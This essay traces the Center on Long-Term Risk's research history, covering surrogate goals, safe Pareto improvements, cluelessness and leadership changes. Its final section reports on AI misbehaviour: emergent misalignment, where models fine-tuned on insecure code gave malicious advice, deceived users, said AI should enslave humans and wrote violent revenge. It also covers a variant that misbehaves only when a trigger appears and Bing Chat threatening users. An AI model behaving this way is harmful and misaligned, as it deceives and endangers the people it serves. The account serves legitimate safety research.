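A different approach is to accept that some threats will fail and try to make the failures harmless. Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016 while at FRI, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann published the first blog post about it in 2017, calling it "surrogate goals". The post was a runner-up for an AI alignment prize, according to an earlier list of such work by the Center. Timelines dates FRI's publication of the post to 20 February 2018.

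In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagined an agent, Alice, who fears that an extortionist will threaten to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also cares very strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. The extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of killing her. If she refuses to pay and he carries out that threat, he makes the sphere but Alice survives.

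Humans can't easily adopt such a goal, but an AI's designers might be able to give it one. Baumann wondered if people's fury at flag burning might be a natural example, since burning a flag does little damage to a country.

Suppose a threatener demands 10 from an AI's owner and threatens to cause a loss of 100. The AI gives in 60% of the time, and the threatener backs down 35% of the time. In the remaining 5%, neither gives in and the threatener carries out the threat. The owner's expected loss from carried-out threats is 0.05 × 100 = 5.

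| What happens | Probability | Owner's loss without a surrogate goal | Owner's loss with a surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI gives in | 60% | 10 | 10 |
| The threatener backs down | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| The threatener carries out the threat | 5% | 100 | 0 |
| Expected loss | | 11 | 6 |

For this to work, the AI must take the threat against the sphere exactly as seriously as it would have taken the threat to cause a loss of 100. It then gives in as often as before, so the threatener gains as much as before. The owner loses less because she never cared about the sphere. She still expects to lose 6 to extortion, and Baumann didn't claim to solve that part of the problem.

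The threatener also needs a reason to target the surrogate goal. In Clifton's example, the threatener loses 2 by carrying out a threat against the original goal and 1.9 by carrying out one against the surrogate goal. This small difference is enough to make the surrogate goal the better target. A large difference would be a mistake because it would encourage more threats. Baumann also warned against making threats less attractive, since threateners might then punish the agent for adopting the surrogate goal by targeting what it originally cared about. He recommended changing the attractiveness of threats as little as possible.

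Baumann and Clifton discussed several other difficulties:

- The threatener must believe that the agent really has the new goal. Once Alice has adopted it, she has an incentive to keep it secret, so she should announce the change beforehand. An AI might let others inspect or simulate it, or have the surrogate goal from the start.
- The goal must not distract the agent from its other work. Platinum spheres of exactly that size are conveniently rare. Alice could also object to the spheres only when someone makes them as a threat, but then she would need a reliable way to distinguish threats from ordinary trade.
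- The new goal must be separate from the old one. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would target both goals at once.
- An agent that has come to care about spheres may want another surrogate goal to protect them, and so on. Every new goal has to be a bit cheaper to threaten than the last, so the agent could end up giving away much more than it would have with one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had considered a similar idea, thought that this kind of instability defeated it. Baumann replied that the agent could bind itself not to change its goals again.

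Baumann added in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive it is to threaten one goal rather than the other. The small discount in Clifton's example is therefore hard to get right. It is even harder with many agents, because if each member of a family chooses a different surrogate goal, an extortionist who wants to pressure them all at once may go back to threatening the original goal.

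### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) leaves nobody worse off regardless of how the agents would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the term and defined it exactly.

They imagined two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert full of oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to claim the desert with an army or yield it. If both send armies, they fight a devastating war. Neither parliament knows what the commissions will decide, but together the parliaments can tell the commissions to leave the armies at home and to treat two competing unarmed claims as if they were a war. The commissions then face the same choices with the same stakes, so they should claim or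 yield as they would have before. If they would have caused a war, they now cause a harmless dispute between two leaders.

In the formal definition, Γ is the original game and Γˢ is the game that the commissions play under their new instructions. Π(Γ) is whatever outcome they reach in the original game, and uᵢ is the payoff to player i by that player's real preferences. Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if, with certainty and for every player i,

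uᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)).

The parliaments can know that this inequality holds without knowing either outcome if the commissions meet two conditions. The commissions must never choose an option when another would be better for them whatever the opponent does, and they must play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other's, because otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed rival.

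Surrogate goals are an SPI, and so is the territorial lottery if the countries first bargain as they normally would and use the simulator only when the talks fail. Agents can benefit from an SPI without agreeing on what would be fair, which is its main advantage over Clifton's careful commitments.

Not every game has an SPI, and Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that it can be very hard to tell whether a large game does. There must be some room for improvement. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) creates this room by letting players pay each other. In its version of Chicken, the second player can also concede, which gives 8 to the first player and nothing to the second. The second player would never do this without compensation because swerving always gives them more. But the players can agree in advance that if the first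 would have dared and the second would have swerved, the second will concede and the first will pay them 3. They make similar arrangements for the other outcomes.

| What the players would have done | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

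Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives are unchanged and they should make the same choices. No player is worse off in any row, even if each was confident that the other would swerve. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing such payments made SPIs available much more often.

Even if an SPI exists, each party has to want it, and an agent may fear that agreeing to it will weaken its position. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé studied this problem at CLR in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). In one of their examples, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their owners. Each owner's favorite time is worth 3 to her and 1 to the other, a third time is worth 1 to both, and failing to meet is worth nothing. If each assistant is sure that the other will yield, each insists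 on its own owner's favorite time and the meeting doesn't happen.

The assistants can avoid this by using programs that renegotiate. Each program first works out what ordinary bargaining would produce. If the result is wasteful and both programs accept the same improvement, they switch to it. Here they would meet at the third time. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that each player expects to do at least as well by being willing to renegotiate as by refusing, as long as it believes the other won't punish it for this. Under similar assumptions, each player can expect at least the lowest payoff it would get from any efficient agreement, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the example, that lowest payoff is 1 for each owner.

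A payoff of 1 is not much compared with 3, but in a conflict between powerful AI systems, the difference between the worst efficient agreement and no agreement could be enormous. However, the proof relies on the strong assumptions that the programs can read each other's code exactly and that both parties take part in this kind of negotiation, so it doesn't show that real AI systems would use SPIs.

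### The danger of helping threateners

In the agenda, Clifton raised the objection that someone who learns how to make AI commitments credible can use the knowledge for threats as well as promises. He added that naive use of idealized models of rationality could do more harm than good, as critics have said of some Cold War strategy. His only answer at the time was that the dangers of the research needed study too. In its review of 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that it had developed more considered views on how its work might backfire.

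CLR's fuller reply is to favor tools that don't shift bargaining power. In its 2026 agenda on SPIs, CLR argues that surrogate goals and simulated conflict leave each party's demands unchanged, so they neither make conflict more likely, as higher demands would, nor make the parties easier to exploit, as lower demands would. Baumann's advice to keep threats exactly as attractive as before was an early form of the same answer.

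CLR says this holds only if all else is equal, which may be hard to ensure. An agent that expects failed negotiations to be harmless might demand more, just as some people take more risks once they have insurance. In the example of the AI's owner, the surrogate goal lowers her expected loss from 11 to 6. If it also made threats twice as common, her expected loss would be 12, which is worse than the original 11. A person who believes that nothing can make up for the worst suffering might accept this anyway, because any threats carried out would still be harmless. CLR expects parties to join an SPI only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more, but it hasn't settled exactly how to define this condition.

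The reply is fairly convincing for surrogate goals and simulated conflict, which are meant to reduce the damage from failed bargaining without giving either side more bargaining power. It is less convincing for the rest of Clifton's agenda. General research on how AI systems can make binding commitments, read one another's code or prove their intentions is useful to anyone who wants to make a believable threat, and CLR can't control who uses it once it is published.

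### How far the focus narrowed

The focus on AI conflict was narrower than FRI's early work on wild animals, consciousness and the ethics of suffering, but it was never exclusive. In its plans for 2020, the organization listed many topics outside Clifton's agenda that it considered "very important", including rights for sentient digital minds, the risks of genetic enhancement, and AI systems that almost, but not quite, share human values. It called the topics a menu for its researchers and expected to cover only a small part of them.

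In 2020 David Althaus and Tobias Baumann began another line of research with *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. According to the summary on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, they were concerned with dictators who had highly narcissistic and psychopathic traits. Such a person could do far more damage with the help of transformative AI. CLR also began to investigate whether AI systems might themselves come to want to create suffering.

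CLR made malevolence its second focus area for 2021. It planned to study the relevant science, technologies and policies, and to work out how important malevolence was compared with conflict. This was a considerable change from 2017, when Max Daniel called deliberate cruelty a very small part of the danger.

Five of the ten entries in CLR's list of public research for 2020 are about conflict and cooperation. The others include Althaus and Baumann's post, a series by Gloor on whether there are objective moral truths, and three posts by Kokotajlo on AI takeover, forecasting and persuasion. Several authors on the list worked elsewhere.

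By 2022 CLR named AI conflict, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) and s-risk macrostrategy as its main programs, and malevolence was no longer one of them. Macrostrategy is research on the questions behind an organization's priorities, such as which s-risks are most likely and whether conflict is the best problem to work on. Seven researchers belonged to the conflict group that year and three worked mainly on other subjects, so conflict was still the largest program.

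ECL is the idea that an agent can cooperate with distant agents it will never meet, because its choice is evidence of what similar agents will choose. Clifton explained it with a game by the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people, chosen for their good reasoning, each receive a letter and can't communicate. Anyone who answers "C" gives $2 to each of the others, and anyone who answers "D" gets $5. Each person receives $38 (19 × $2) if everyone answers "C", but only $5 if everyone answers "D".

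One person's answer can't change the others', so "D" always earns her $5 more. But if she thinks the others reason just as she does, her choosing "C" is evidence that they will too. ECL applies this reasoning to a universe that may contain a vast number of agents with different goals. An agent that wants others to take its goals into account should take theirs into account, even though the agents can never communicate. Oesterheld had published this argument in 2017. In a 2019 working paper, he, William MacAskill and others argued that the stakes could justify acting on such evidence even for someone who doubts that it should count.

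ECL is much more speculative than the research on threats. It depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on assumptions about the size of the universe. Clifton acknowledged that nobody had a satisfactory account of when two decisions are linked in the way ECL requires, and that it may be very hard to learn what distant agents want. ECL was still closely related to CLR's main subject, because if the argument is right, it is even more important to build AI systems that cooperate well with agents whose values they don't share.

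CLR's output in these years is hard to judge by counting publications. It circulated nine internal papers at its workshops in 2019 but admitted that it had written less than planned. In 2021 it published twelve research reports, and two workshops at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, accepted its paper *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. In 2022 the conflict group hadn't shared most of its new research with the intended readers, partly because much of it was unfinished.

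The work on SPIs has the strongest outside support. A peer-reviewed journal published Oesterheld and Conitzer's article, an international conference on multi-agent systems accepted the paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues for 2025, and researchers at American universities are still developing the theory. This shows that specialists take the mathematics seriously, but not that SPIs will prevent suffering.

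CLR's research on conflict also became more experimental. In 2022 the conflict group began developing tests of how language models reason about cooperation and conflict. By June 2024 CLR had a separate agenda for measuring such behavior. An earlier note on the web page of Clifton's agenda referred readers to it.

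## Cluelessness and the change of leadership in 2025

Jesse Clifton resigned as CLR's executive director in January 2025 because he no longer thought anyone could tell whether work on s-risks would reduce or increase suffering. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. It affects the weakest part of FRI's original case, the claim that people can do something about s-risks now.

### How cluelessness differs from uncertainty

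A person is clueless about an action if she has no adequate grounds to judge whether its total effects are good or bad in expectation. She can be uncertain about the outcome without being clueless. If she bets $1 on a fair coin for a chance to win $3, she may well lose, but she knows the bet is good in expectation.

A probability can be exact even when there is little evidence. The philosopher James Joyce imagined an urn in which every coin biased toward grey has a counterpart equally biased toward black. Someone who draws a coin knows nothing about its bias, but should still give grey a probability of 50% because the possible biases are symmetrical. Some remote consequences look symmetrical too. In *AMA*, a public question session in July 2026, a reader mentioned someone who rescues the young Hitler. The rescuer has no more reason to expect the child to become a dictator than a great benefactor,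 so these possibilities seem to cancel out, and she should save him.

In the harder cases, there are real reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. CLR's research on binding commitments is an example, since it could make both promises and threats by AI systems more credible. The two effects may not be equally large, and it is hard to say which is larger.

### The argument and an example

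Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at CLR, made the most detailed case for cluelessness in a series of forum posts, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*. The third post, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, appeared in June 2025, several months after Clifton resigned. Clifton had contributed to the thinking behind it as lead author of *Winning isn't enough*, one of two essays that DiGiovanni recommends as background.

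In a comment from 2024 or earlier, DiGiovanni still had "some hope" that people could forecast long-term effects well enough, at least in some circumstances. But he already thought longtermists were much too confident about having a positive effect.

In *Cluelessness* (2026), DiGiovanni divided his argument into a normative, a conceptual and an empirical premise. In plainer terms, it has four steps:

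1. Anyone who prefers an action because of its consequences for everyone needs reason to expect its total consequences to be better. It isn't enough that the action follows a sensible rule of thumb.
2. Every action has a great many long-run effects. People have never thought of some of them and can picture most of the others only in crude outline.
3. The evidence therefore doesn't justify one exact probability or value for these effects. Many different figures are equally defensible.
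4. Some of the defensible figures make the action good in expectation, and others make it bad.

DiGiovanni concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on these grounds. The first step doesn't require people to calculate exact expected values. Clifton has suggested thinking of an action's expected value as the value a vastly more powerful reasoner with the same evidence would assign to it. An ordinary person then needs some reason to believe that this reasoner would favor the action.

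Suppose a project will either lower or raise s-risk by one unit. The evidence allows any probability p between 40% and 60% that the project will lower it. The expected reduction in s-risk is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1,

which is −0.2 if p is 40% and +0.2 if p is 60%. The project is harmful in expectation at one end of the range and helpful at the other, and nothing in the evidence favors one end.

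Cluelessness isn't the same as neutrality, so the midpoint of the range doesn't show that the project is neutral. Suppose the project would also certainly reduce s-risk by an extra 0.01 units. That would make an exactly neutral project worth doing. But if the range is the correct description, the expected reduction now lies between −0.19 and +0.21, and it is as unclear as before whether the project is worth doing. DiGiovanni also denies that the range contains a true value that more thought would reveal.

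A wide range doesn't always make someone clueless. If the evidence allowed anything from 52% to 92%, the expected reduction would lie between 0.04 and 0.84, and the project would be good at every value in that range. The argument therefore depends on the fourth step, which requires the ranges for the real projects altruists choose between to include both good and bad values.

### The evidence that the range is so wide

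DiGiovanni gives two reasons for thinking that it does. The first is that people compare broad categories, such as a future run by humans and one run by misaligned AI. Each contains countless possible worlds, some much better than others, and its average value depends on things like contact with alien civilizations. The second is that the possibilities people have thought of may be a biased sample, perhaps because people notice the interesting ones first.

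He also points out that effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good action seem bad. For example, persuading people to eat less beef seems to help animals, but those people may eat chicken or fish instead. These animals are much smaller, so the same amount of meat requires many more of them. Similarly, early warnings about the dangers of AI may have drawn people into building it. If such discoveries have been common, more will probably follow.

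The reader who had mentioned Hitler's rescue was not convinced by this history. He had heard by 2015 that warnings about AI might backfire, and he thought he had first read about the problem with small animals in a 2007 post by Brian Tomasik. He said people had known of these dangers but had misjudged their size. He added that effective altruists were still discussing mostly the same considerations as in 2016, but more precisely. DiGiovanni replied that people may have known of the dangers only in outline and given them too little weight because they couldn't picture how the harm would happen.

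His reply is plausible for the warnings about AI, but it makes the historical evidence hard to test, because almost any misjudgment could count as a case of knowing something only in outline. Another participant suggested a better, older example, the Chinese alchemists who discovered gunpowder while looking for eternal life. They could hardly have assigned a sensible probability to modern warfare.

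The problem is particularly serious for CLR because the outcomes it wants to prevent are improbable. If a project lowers the probability of one s-risk from 1% to 0.9% but raises that of another, equally bad s-risk by 0.1 percentage points, the gain disappears. Nobody can measure effects of this size on events that have never happened. Suffering-focused ethics doesn't help, since even a person who cares only about suffering needs to know whether total suffering will go up or down.

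### The case for acting on a best guess

The most common reply is that people have to act anyway, so they should settle on their best guess. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, compares this to a game in which a gunman forces someone to name an exact minute. The person can't be that precise, but should still choose as well as possible. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose gives a person no reason to think her choice has better consequences. In the example of the project, she could say 51% but could just as well say 49%, which would lead to the opposite decision.

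Another reply uses a money pump. Suppose a woman can't compare project A with project B, but prefers A plus a dollar to A alone. She starts with A plus a dollar, exchanges it for B, and then exchanges B for plain A, because neither option seems better in either exchange. She has lost a dollar for nothing. Someone who gives every option an exact value can avoid such losses. DiGiovanni answers that the argument assumes she must ignore, at each step, the options she has already given up. If she may take them into account, she can refuse the second exchange.

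Gregory Lewis, who has written about forecasting on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more practical case. Good forecasters beat chance on difficult geopolitical questions even though they can't fully justify their figures. Lewis suggests that intuitions about the far future may also be slightly better than chance, which would be enough. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence for such intuitions. But he doubts that skill at predicting elections and wars carries over to space colonization or superintelligent AI, and he sees no clear way to weigh this evidence against the reasons for distrust. The disagreement is unlikely to end soon, because forecasters can't check their predictions about the next million years. According to *The Learning Trap*, a 2026 essay that tests the practical case on simulated agents, the debate had stalled, with the two sides trading intuitions.

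Philosophers such as William MacAskill assume that unforeseen harms and benefits cancel out, as they do for the rescuer. DiGiovanni objects that people do have information about the unforeseen effects, though it points in several directions. Someone who discovers a new way for a project to go wrong should probably revise her opinion of the dangers she hasn't discovered. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the unforeseen harms and benefits balanced exactly. One commenter answered that such information would refute cluelessness, because people could use it to correct their estimates. DiGiovanni replied that not knowing which way to correct an estimate is different from knowing that it needs no correction.

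The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that the argument would also apply to everyday life, where people never foresee everything but are not clueless. DiGiovanni holds that cluelessness begins when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He thinks people understand everyday problems well enough to compare options without relying on such choices, but that nobody understands the good of all sentient beings across the universe that well.

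This is a reasonable test, but it doesn't show that every comparison fails it, and DiGiovanni doesn't claim to be certain. In August 2026 he wrote that people are "probably" clueless about any two actions, and that he was unsure whether the evidence supports his empirical premise. He also thinks disagreements about that premise depend partly on intuitions that are hard to explain. The argument gives good reason to distrust confident claims about the far future, but it is less successful in showing that nobody can ever have a justified preference between two projects.

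### Setting aside the effects one can't judge

Clifton and two members of his team, DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé, developed a different response with Sylvester Kollin in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), whose abstract is on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page. The paper starts from the common-sense idea that people should ignore the consequences they are clueless about and decide on the basis of the rest. For example, a donation may clearly help a sick child today and have unknowable effects on people born in a thousand years. On this view, the donor can leave those people out of the decision and help the child.

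They propose two versions. In the "bottom-up" version, the donor considers the possible beneficiaries one at a time, leaves out those for whom she can't tell which option is better, and decides based on the rest. In the "top-down" version, she looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for which she can tell what would be best, and decides based on those groups. The bottom-up version can recommend an option that is worse however things turn out. Both can produce circular rankings, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but the paper includes a way to keep people from losing out by following them.

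Kollin and his co-authors conclude that bracketing favors helping people and animals in the near term over trying to improve the far future. Someone convinced by both the problem of cluelessness and this solution still has reason to help others in the near term, but little reason to do CLR's work on s-risks.

DiGiovanni himself thinks that a recommendation reached by bracketing has less moral weight than one that takes all the consequences into account. But such a recommendation still feels weighty to him in some cases, such as sparing a loved one pointless pain, even though he is probably clueless about how doing so will affect their life as a whole.

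### Clifton's resignation

In the announcement of 31 January 2025, Clifton wrote that he had found arguments for cluelessness increasingly convincing over the previous year or so. He was now clueless about whether trying to reduce s-risks would lower or raise total expected suffering, and he thought the same might be true of trying to improve welfare in general. He concluded that it didn't make sense for him to lead CLR.

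CLR then had three teams, for conceptual research, empirical research, and community and engagement. The other members of the conceptual team, DiGiovanni, Macé and Anni Leskelä, had come to a similar view. The rest of the staff and the board had not, and still supported CLR's existing priorities. The division is unsurprising, because the conceptual team had the most reason to study the question. Their agreement may show that the argument persuades people who examine it closely. But the four worked together and discussed the subject, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent judgments would be.

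There is little reason to doubt Clifton's explanation. He had thought for six years that reducing s-risks was the most important thing in the world, and he wrote that giving up this hope came with "no small sense of loss". If he had only wanted a graceful way out, he could have given an explanation that was less awkward for his employer.

Clifton planned to split his time between CLR, where he would mainly help with the transition, and the grantmaker Polaris Ventures, where he would lead animal welfare funding and help with AI grants. Polaris had not changed its view of cluelessness and was funding animal welfare on a small scale to diversify. Clifton thought his values as a whole were more likely to favor animal welfare work than his previous work, but he wasn't confident that animal welfare work avoided the problem of cluelessness. The move is consistent with the case for near-term work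 in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, though he didn't give this as his reason. He still wanted people working on s-risks to succeed by their own standards.

Readers of the announcement were sympathetic. One called his departure a huge loss for AI safety and thought his 2019 research agenda read even better in 2025. Another believed that nearly all of an action's effects occur within the first hundred years or so. If this is right, neither cluelessness about the far future nor most work on s-risks matters much.

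### The successors' answer

Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor interim research director. Both had started at CLR as summer research fellows, Cook in 2021 and Taylor in 2022. Cook had led the community team for a few months, and Taylor had led the empirical team.

They wrote in the same announcement that they took the arguments seriously. They agreed that long-term consequences are hard to predict, that people are probably unaware of many important considerations, and that the low probability of s-risks makes it harder to find reliable ways to prevent them. They were still convinced that CLR should continue its mission, and they planned to review its direction in light of the internal research on these problems and recent advances in AI.

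Cook and Taylor accepted much of the second step of the argument but didn't explain which of the other steps they rejected. The work they started that year suggests they may have thought careful research could narrow the range enough to find some projects that are good throughout it.

### Robustness and "strategic readiness"

In its 2025 summer update, the Center on Long-Term Risk described a new line of conceptual research called strategic readiness. It aimed to work out which interventions would reduce s-risks and when to use them, because many that seem attractive backfire. For example, if researchers found a way to make AI systems less spiteful, CLR wanted to be able to tell whether using it might make things worse.

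DiGiovanni explained part of this work in *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, a short memo of November 2025 based on a framework by Leskelä. An intervention is robust to the extent that the argument for it doesn't depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate. The memo separates two requirements:

- Outcome robustness means that it would be good to change the thing one is trying to change. DiGiovanni doubts that this holds for making sure that humans, and not a misaligned AI, colonize space, because either future could turn out in so many ways.
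- Implementation robustness means that the intervention would change this thing in the intended direction, without changing other things in ways that outweigh the benefit. AI safety work could fail the first part by making AI companies complacent, and so raise the risk of an AI takeover. It could fail the second part by making a great-power war with new weapons more likely.

An intervention can easily meet one requirement and fail the other. Suppose a project makes a good future 5 percentage points more likely, a terrible one 1 point more likely, and a mediocre one 6 points less likely. The good future is 1 to 10 units better than the mediocre one, and the terrible one is 1 to 100 units worse. The order of the three futures is certain, and the project is five times as likely to help as to harm. But its expected effect could be anything from 0.05 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.95 to 0.05 × 10 − 0.01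 × 1 = +0.49.

The framework helps researchers find where a plan is fragile, but it doesn't guarantee that any plan will pass. Some effective altruists think the safest choice is to build capacity, by saving money, doing research or increasing the influence of people who share their values, and to let better-informed successors decide what to do. One critic of DiGiovanni argued that unawareness makes this more attractive, since those successors could act on considerations nobody has thought of yet. DiGiovanni replied that building capacity probably has large side effects too, for instance on which values or institutions become permanent, and that these may well outweigh the intended benefit. He thinks CLR would need to understand the world much better before it could identify an intervention that passes. In his view this is possible in principle, perhaps with the help of advanced AI, but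 very hard.

In December 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that much of its research on strategic readiness remained private and had mainly supported its two other agendas, on AI personas and SPIs. In 2026 it planned to look for conditions under which that work could safely be put into practice, and for events that would indicate when to do so. It also hoped to hire a researcher to "ensure continuity", which suggests it was short of people for this work. Its summer 2026 update doesn't list strategic readiness as a separate stream, although one of that summer's research fellows was working on s-risk macrostrategy. The work may have become part of the other two agendas, or CLR may have had nobody to do it.

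### Taylor's departure

Taylor had taken the position provisionally. In January she gave herself four months to explore other options before deciding whether to commit to CLR. That summer, CLR announced that she would leave at the end of August to become a researcher at Forethought, which studies how to prepare for advanced AI. She thought she could do more good by working on other longtermist priorities, largely because she didn't hold a suffering-focused ethical view, according to a footnote.

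Her reasons were quite different from Clifton's. He still cared about reducing s-risks but no longer believed he could expect to do it, whereas she disagreed with CLR about how much priority suffering should have and didn't cite cluelessness. FRI had long since stopped expecting all its staff to share its values, but someone without a suffering-focused view has less reason to stay if other longtermist work seems more valuable.

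CLR had now lost its executive and research directors within eight months. Taylor stayed until the summer fellowship ended, and Cook remained managing director. CLR expected to settle its research priorities and leadership by mid-August and to announce more in early autumn. By December, Niels Warncke was leading the empirical research, and CLR reported that departures in 2024 and 2025 had forced it to neglect much of its community building.

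### DiGiovanni's work on safe Pareto improvements

DiGiovanni stayed at CLR and, by the summer of 2026, was leading its work on SPIs. In April he had published *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), in which he called SPIs "unusually robust" and wrote that making AI systems more likely to use them "seems promising overall". In June he published his summary of the argument that nobody is justified in preferring any action on the basis of its total consequences. The EA Forum held an essay competition on this argument, which DiGiovanni helped judge, and devoted a week in August to selected entries. He wrote during the debate that he had found none of the counterexamples persuasive.

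These positions are easier to reconcile if "robust" has a narrower meaning in the agenda, where it refers mainly to two advantages SPIs have over other ways of reducing conflict. They needn't shift bargaining power or depend on agreement about fairness. In his July discussion of cluelessness, DiGiovanni called an intervention robust only if the verdict that it is good in expectation doesn't depend on arbitrary choices about unknown considerations. An SPI can be robust in the first sense but not the second. DiGiovanni also warns in the agenda of what, in his memo's terms, is a failure of implementation robustness. Attempts to keep SPIs available could have large negative side effects, for example by delaying commitments that would have supported them.

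His writings suggest some possible reasons why he considers the work worth doing, though none directly explains his own choice. He holds that cluelessness leaves other values intact, such as honesty and compassion, and that people can act on these when considering total consequences gives no guidance. In *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, he suggested that people can care for strangers on this basis, much as they care for those they love, but he said he had no "fleshed-out theory". The title of another of his essays, *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), refers to setting some reasons for action aside.

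But DiGiovanni doesn't think that such values clearly favor AI safety. In a comment on the competition, he compared preventing AI misalignment with studying a branch of philosophy that does nobody any good. He saw preventing misalignment as clearly preferable only if its total consequences were better, and he thinks people probably can't justify that kind of judgment.

He comes closest to an answer in his summary of the argument, where he imagines someone who has no clue whether an ideal reasoner would favor work on AI risk but does it because nobody has offered anything better. He accepts that she may behave exactly like someone who is confident of doing good, but he thinks admitting the difference will make her more willing to change course if something better comes along.

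## Harmful AI personas and safe bargaining as the new priorities

By the end of 2025, CLR had settled on two research agendas. Its empirical team studies how language models develop malicious characters and how developers could prevent this. Its conceptual work aims to ensure that future AI systems can still use SPIs when they bargain. The SPI work grew directly out of CLR's research on conflict, while the persona work goes beyond it, because a cruel AI could cause suffering even without a conflict.

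### What an AI persona is

A language model first learns to predict text written by a huge number of people, so it learns to imitate many kinds of characters. Its developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares this assistant to a character in a story that the model is writing.

CLR loosely defines a persona as a collection of correlated propensities, or tendencies that usually go together. In human writing, for example, a character who cheats his customers is probably also willing to lie to his friends. If training gives a model some of this character's traits, the model may show the others too, without being trained to. Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025), in *A Case for Model Persona Research*, hope this pattern will help researchers predict how models behave in situations their training didn't cover. One of their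 examples is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which briefly threatened users and started fights about the date.

### Why CLR worries about malicious personas

CLR's concern with malicious personas continues FRI's earlier interest in making AI failures less terrible. Unlike an indifferent AI, a sadistic one would have a reason to keep its victims alive. CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda* argues that powerful AI systems with malicious traits could produce outcomes much worse than the destruction of everything valuable, and points out that powerful people with such traits have already caused great suffering.

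CLR was interested in these traits before it adopted the language of personas. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposed ways to detect traits that could make AI systems start or escalate conflicts, including spite (wanting to frustrate what others want), vengefulness (spite toward those who seem to have done wrong) and punitiveness (punishing wrongdoers far too harshly). The persona agenda covers similar traits but gives more attention to sadism and to motives for creating suffering outside conflict. It also focuses more on learning how training produces the traits, and how to steer that training, than on measuring them.

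One unpublished CLR project investigated whether training a model on games with a fixed total payoff makes it spiteful. If two players divide 10 points, a player who gets 7 leaves the other with 3. Training that rewards the 7 gives the same reward to a player who wants more points and one who wants the other to have fewer. These two players behave differently only in games where the total can vary. If the options are 5 points each or 4 for itself and none for the other, a selfish player takes the 5, but a sufficiently spiteful one takes the 4.

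The agenda gives a more general reason for studying personas. Researchers can't examine the AI systems CLR is most concerned about, because nobody has built them, and no single path to catastrophe stands out as likely. CLR therefore looked for research that could be useful in many scenarios. This is sensible, but experiments on current models are still a long way from reducing the risk of astronomical suffering.

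### The emergent misalignment experiment

Eight researchers collaborated on the experiment that made this subject prominent. The first author, Jan Betley, and the last, Owain Evans, both work at the research group Truthful AI. Daniel Tan and Niels Warncke, who are now listed on CLR's persona research, were also authors.

The researchers gave finished language models extra training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to programming requests with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. They then asked the models about unrelated subjects. According to the abstract on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research page, the answers included malicious advice, deception and claims that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Qwen model specialized for programming.

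The comparison groups show that neither extra training nor insecure code is enough by itself to explain the result:

| What the model learned to do | Behavior on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Write insecure code without telling the user | Misaligned in 20% of answers to 8 selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance |
| Write secure code | No emergent misalignment |
| Write the same kind of insecure code for a computer security class | Little or no misalignment |
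| Write insecure code only when a trigger appears | Misaligned only when the trigger appears |

The rates come from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), an independent follow-up. The 6% rate is the better estimate of how often the model misbehaved, because the experimenters chose the eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting answers. Even on those eight, most answers were normal.

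The security class is the most revealing comparison because the code was almost the same, but an assistant who gives it to a student is helping, while one who slips it into a customer's program looks malicious. According to the persona account, training on the customer examples moves the model toward a malicious character, whose other traits then appear in conversations unrelated to code.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment and again found the effect in GPT-4o. But it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They gave one of these models the start of a sentence about being betrayed by someone it had trusted. After training on secure code, it wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described hunting the person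 down with a gun and making them beg for their life.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early preserved an average of 93% of what the models had learned. This makes emergent misalignment easier for a careful developer to avoid, though it doesn't explain why the bad behavior spreads to other subjects.

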